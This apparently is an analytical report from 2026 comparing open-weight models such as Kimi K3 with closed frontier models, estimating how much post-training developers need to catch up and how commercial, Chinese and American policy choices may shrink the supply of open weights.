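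DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sees a larger gap. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that he told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. He and Epoch could both be right, because his estimate concerns the effect of compute on a whole country's AI development, while Epoch's concerns benchmark scores. Developers can also tune models to public benchmarks, which would make Epoch's figure too low for other work.

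An average can hide much longer delays in particular abilities. A model that is one month behind in mathematics, two in coding and nine in factual knowledge is four months behind on average, but a developer using it to build an encyclopedia would care most about the nine-month delay. Kimi K3's scores from July 2026 are uneven in the same way. The table compares them with those of the best closed model that Moonshot listed for each test.

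| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed model listed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 40.0 (Claude Opus 4.8) | +2.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 90.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | +0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −0.5 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 73.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −5.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 (Claude Fable 5) | −7.8 |
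| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 32.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −8.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 (Claude Fable 5) | −9.8 |

On CritPt, K3 also trailed GPT-5.5, which scored 27.1 and had been out since at least May. On BrowseComp, K3 led GPT-5.5 by nearly 7 points. K3's lead on SWE-Marathon is less certain, because Anthropic's safeguards passed 35% of Claude Fable 5's tasks to a fallback model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

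Publishers also create some gaps on purpose. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data and training tasks from the model. In Moonshot's own testing, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of a set of security problems, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. MiniMax has reduced the cyber abilities of the public version of M4 and will offer a separate edition to approved security researchers. A company that wants to build a tool for finding software flaws would have to restore those abilities with its own data and rollouts.

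### From four months to seven

By the time a borrower has finished training, the frontier has moved. Suppose a base is four months behind the best closed model and the borrower needs three months for post-training. If that training added nothing, the result would be seven months behind on release day. Epoch's data show the best score on its index rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so the gap would be

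$$\frac{4+3}{12} \times 14 \approx 8.2 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{4+3}{12} \times 15 \approx 8.8\ \text{points}$$

Post-training must therefore add 8 to 9 points to match the frontier. About 3.6 of those points offset the frontier's rise during the three months of training. Shortening the training to one month would reduce the total to about 6 points.

The gap can be larger because publishers often release weights after the model itself. Moonshot released the weights for K3 11 days after launch and those for K3.1 Pro 12 days after. A developer may also use a base that has been out for some time. Cursor released Composer 2.5 about four months after Kimi K2.5 came out. If K2.5 was already four months behind the frontier, Cursor had eight months to make up, or 9 to 10 points. It came close on coding tests, which is easier than doing so across a whole index.

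The calculation assumes that the borrower starts from a post-trained release, because Epoch measures finished open models. Someone who starts from a base model has to match the publisher's post-training first. The calculation also treats all points as equal, although a point gained from better coding may take far less work than one gained from wider factual knowledge.

### What publishers have gained on the same base

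Two publishers have recently trained existing models further, which gives some idea of how far post-training can close the gap with the frontier in a few months. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, three months after K3. It is a version of K3 with more post-training, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, K3 scored 56.0 in July, 7 points behind Claude Fable 5. K3.1 Pro scored 70, about 2 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model in Moonshot's October comparison. On a test of invented answers, the error rate fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

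Z.ai's improvement took about ten weeks. By its own figures, reproduced by LM Studio, GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, compared with 46.2 for GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version of the command-line test, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks, it rose only from 23.8 to 28.5.

These results make it plausible that post-training can recover 8 or 9 index points, at least in coding and tool use. But they come from the companies that built the models, and neither has disclosed how much compute it used. Moonshot used "significantly greater computing resources" in post-training than it had for K3, according to ANI's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A small developer building on an open base model would probably gain less.

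A developer who builds on an open base model also competes with the company that released it. A developer who began three months of general post-training on K3 in July would have finished just as Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, whose weights became free to download two weeks later. The work would have been worthwhile only if the resulting model was better than K3.1 Pro at something the developer's customers care about. Private data and realistic training tasks are the most likely sources of that advantage.

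### How the supply could shrink

Publishers have commercial reasons to hold back their best weights, because a free download competes with the access they sell. Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed while opening most of the Qwen family. Cheung and Wang describe a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted revenue from paid access. The Global Times reports that Alibaba opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, in December. Alibaba's decisions affect many developers, who have published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models.

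In March 2026, MiniMax first offered M2.7 through paid access only. ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026) linked the decision to the company's stock-market listing and its shareholders' interest in revenue. MiniMax released the weights in April under a licence that restricted commercial use. An employee wrote at the time that colleagues had disagreed about whether to release them. FutureSearch reports that DeepSeek, by contrast, has said it will not switch to closed models.

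The Chinese government may also limit releases. At a roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that publishers of basic models should only have to register them, while frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Cheung and Wang report growing support for such tiers but no legislation as of August. By then, the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. FutureSearch mentions a more recent draft export-control list that covers the weights of top models.

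Rules like these could make future bases older or weaker, but they would not take away weights that people have already downloaded. Each month of review before release would add about 1.2 index points to the gap a borrower has to close. If new releases stopped for a year, the borrower in the example would be 19 months behind instead of seven, a gap of 22 to 24 points.

American chip restrictions could have a similar effect by slowing the publishers. The Global Times cites a CNBC report that the latest restrictions, together with efforts to curb distillation, could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. A wider gap would affect most borrowers, wherever they are, because most of the strongest open bases are Chinese.

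### American open models

More American developers are publishing large models, and Beam is one example. According to VentureBeat, the San Francisco company Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a 399-billion-parameter reasoning model, under Apache 2.0. Thinking Machines has released the weights of Inkling 2 Small. FutureSearch notes that in August 2026 the White House exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release. The exemption removes one possible delay.

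The American models named here are still well behind the best Chinese ones. FutureSearch lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.5, Inkling 2 Small at about 30.6 and Beam at 17.7 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in use in November. Points on this index are not comparable with Epoch's. An American company that switched from Kimi to Inkling for political reasons would start about 16 points lower. Reflection AI has rented enough compute to train a much larger successor to Beam, but FutureSearch gives it an 8% chance of leading the open models at any point before 2028.
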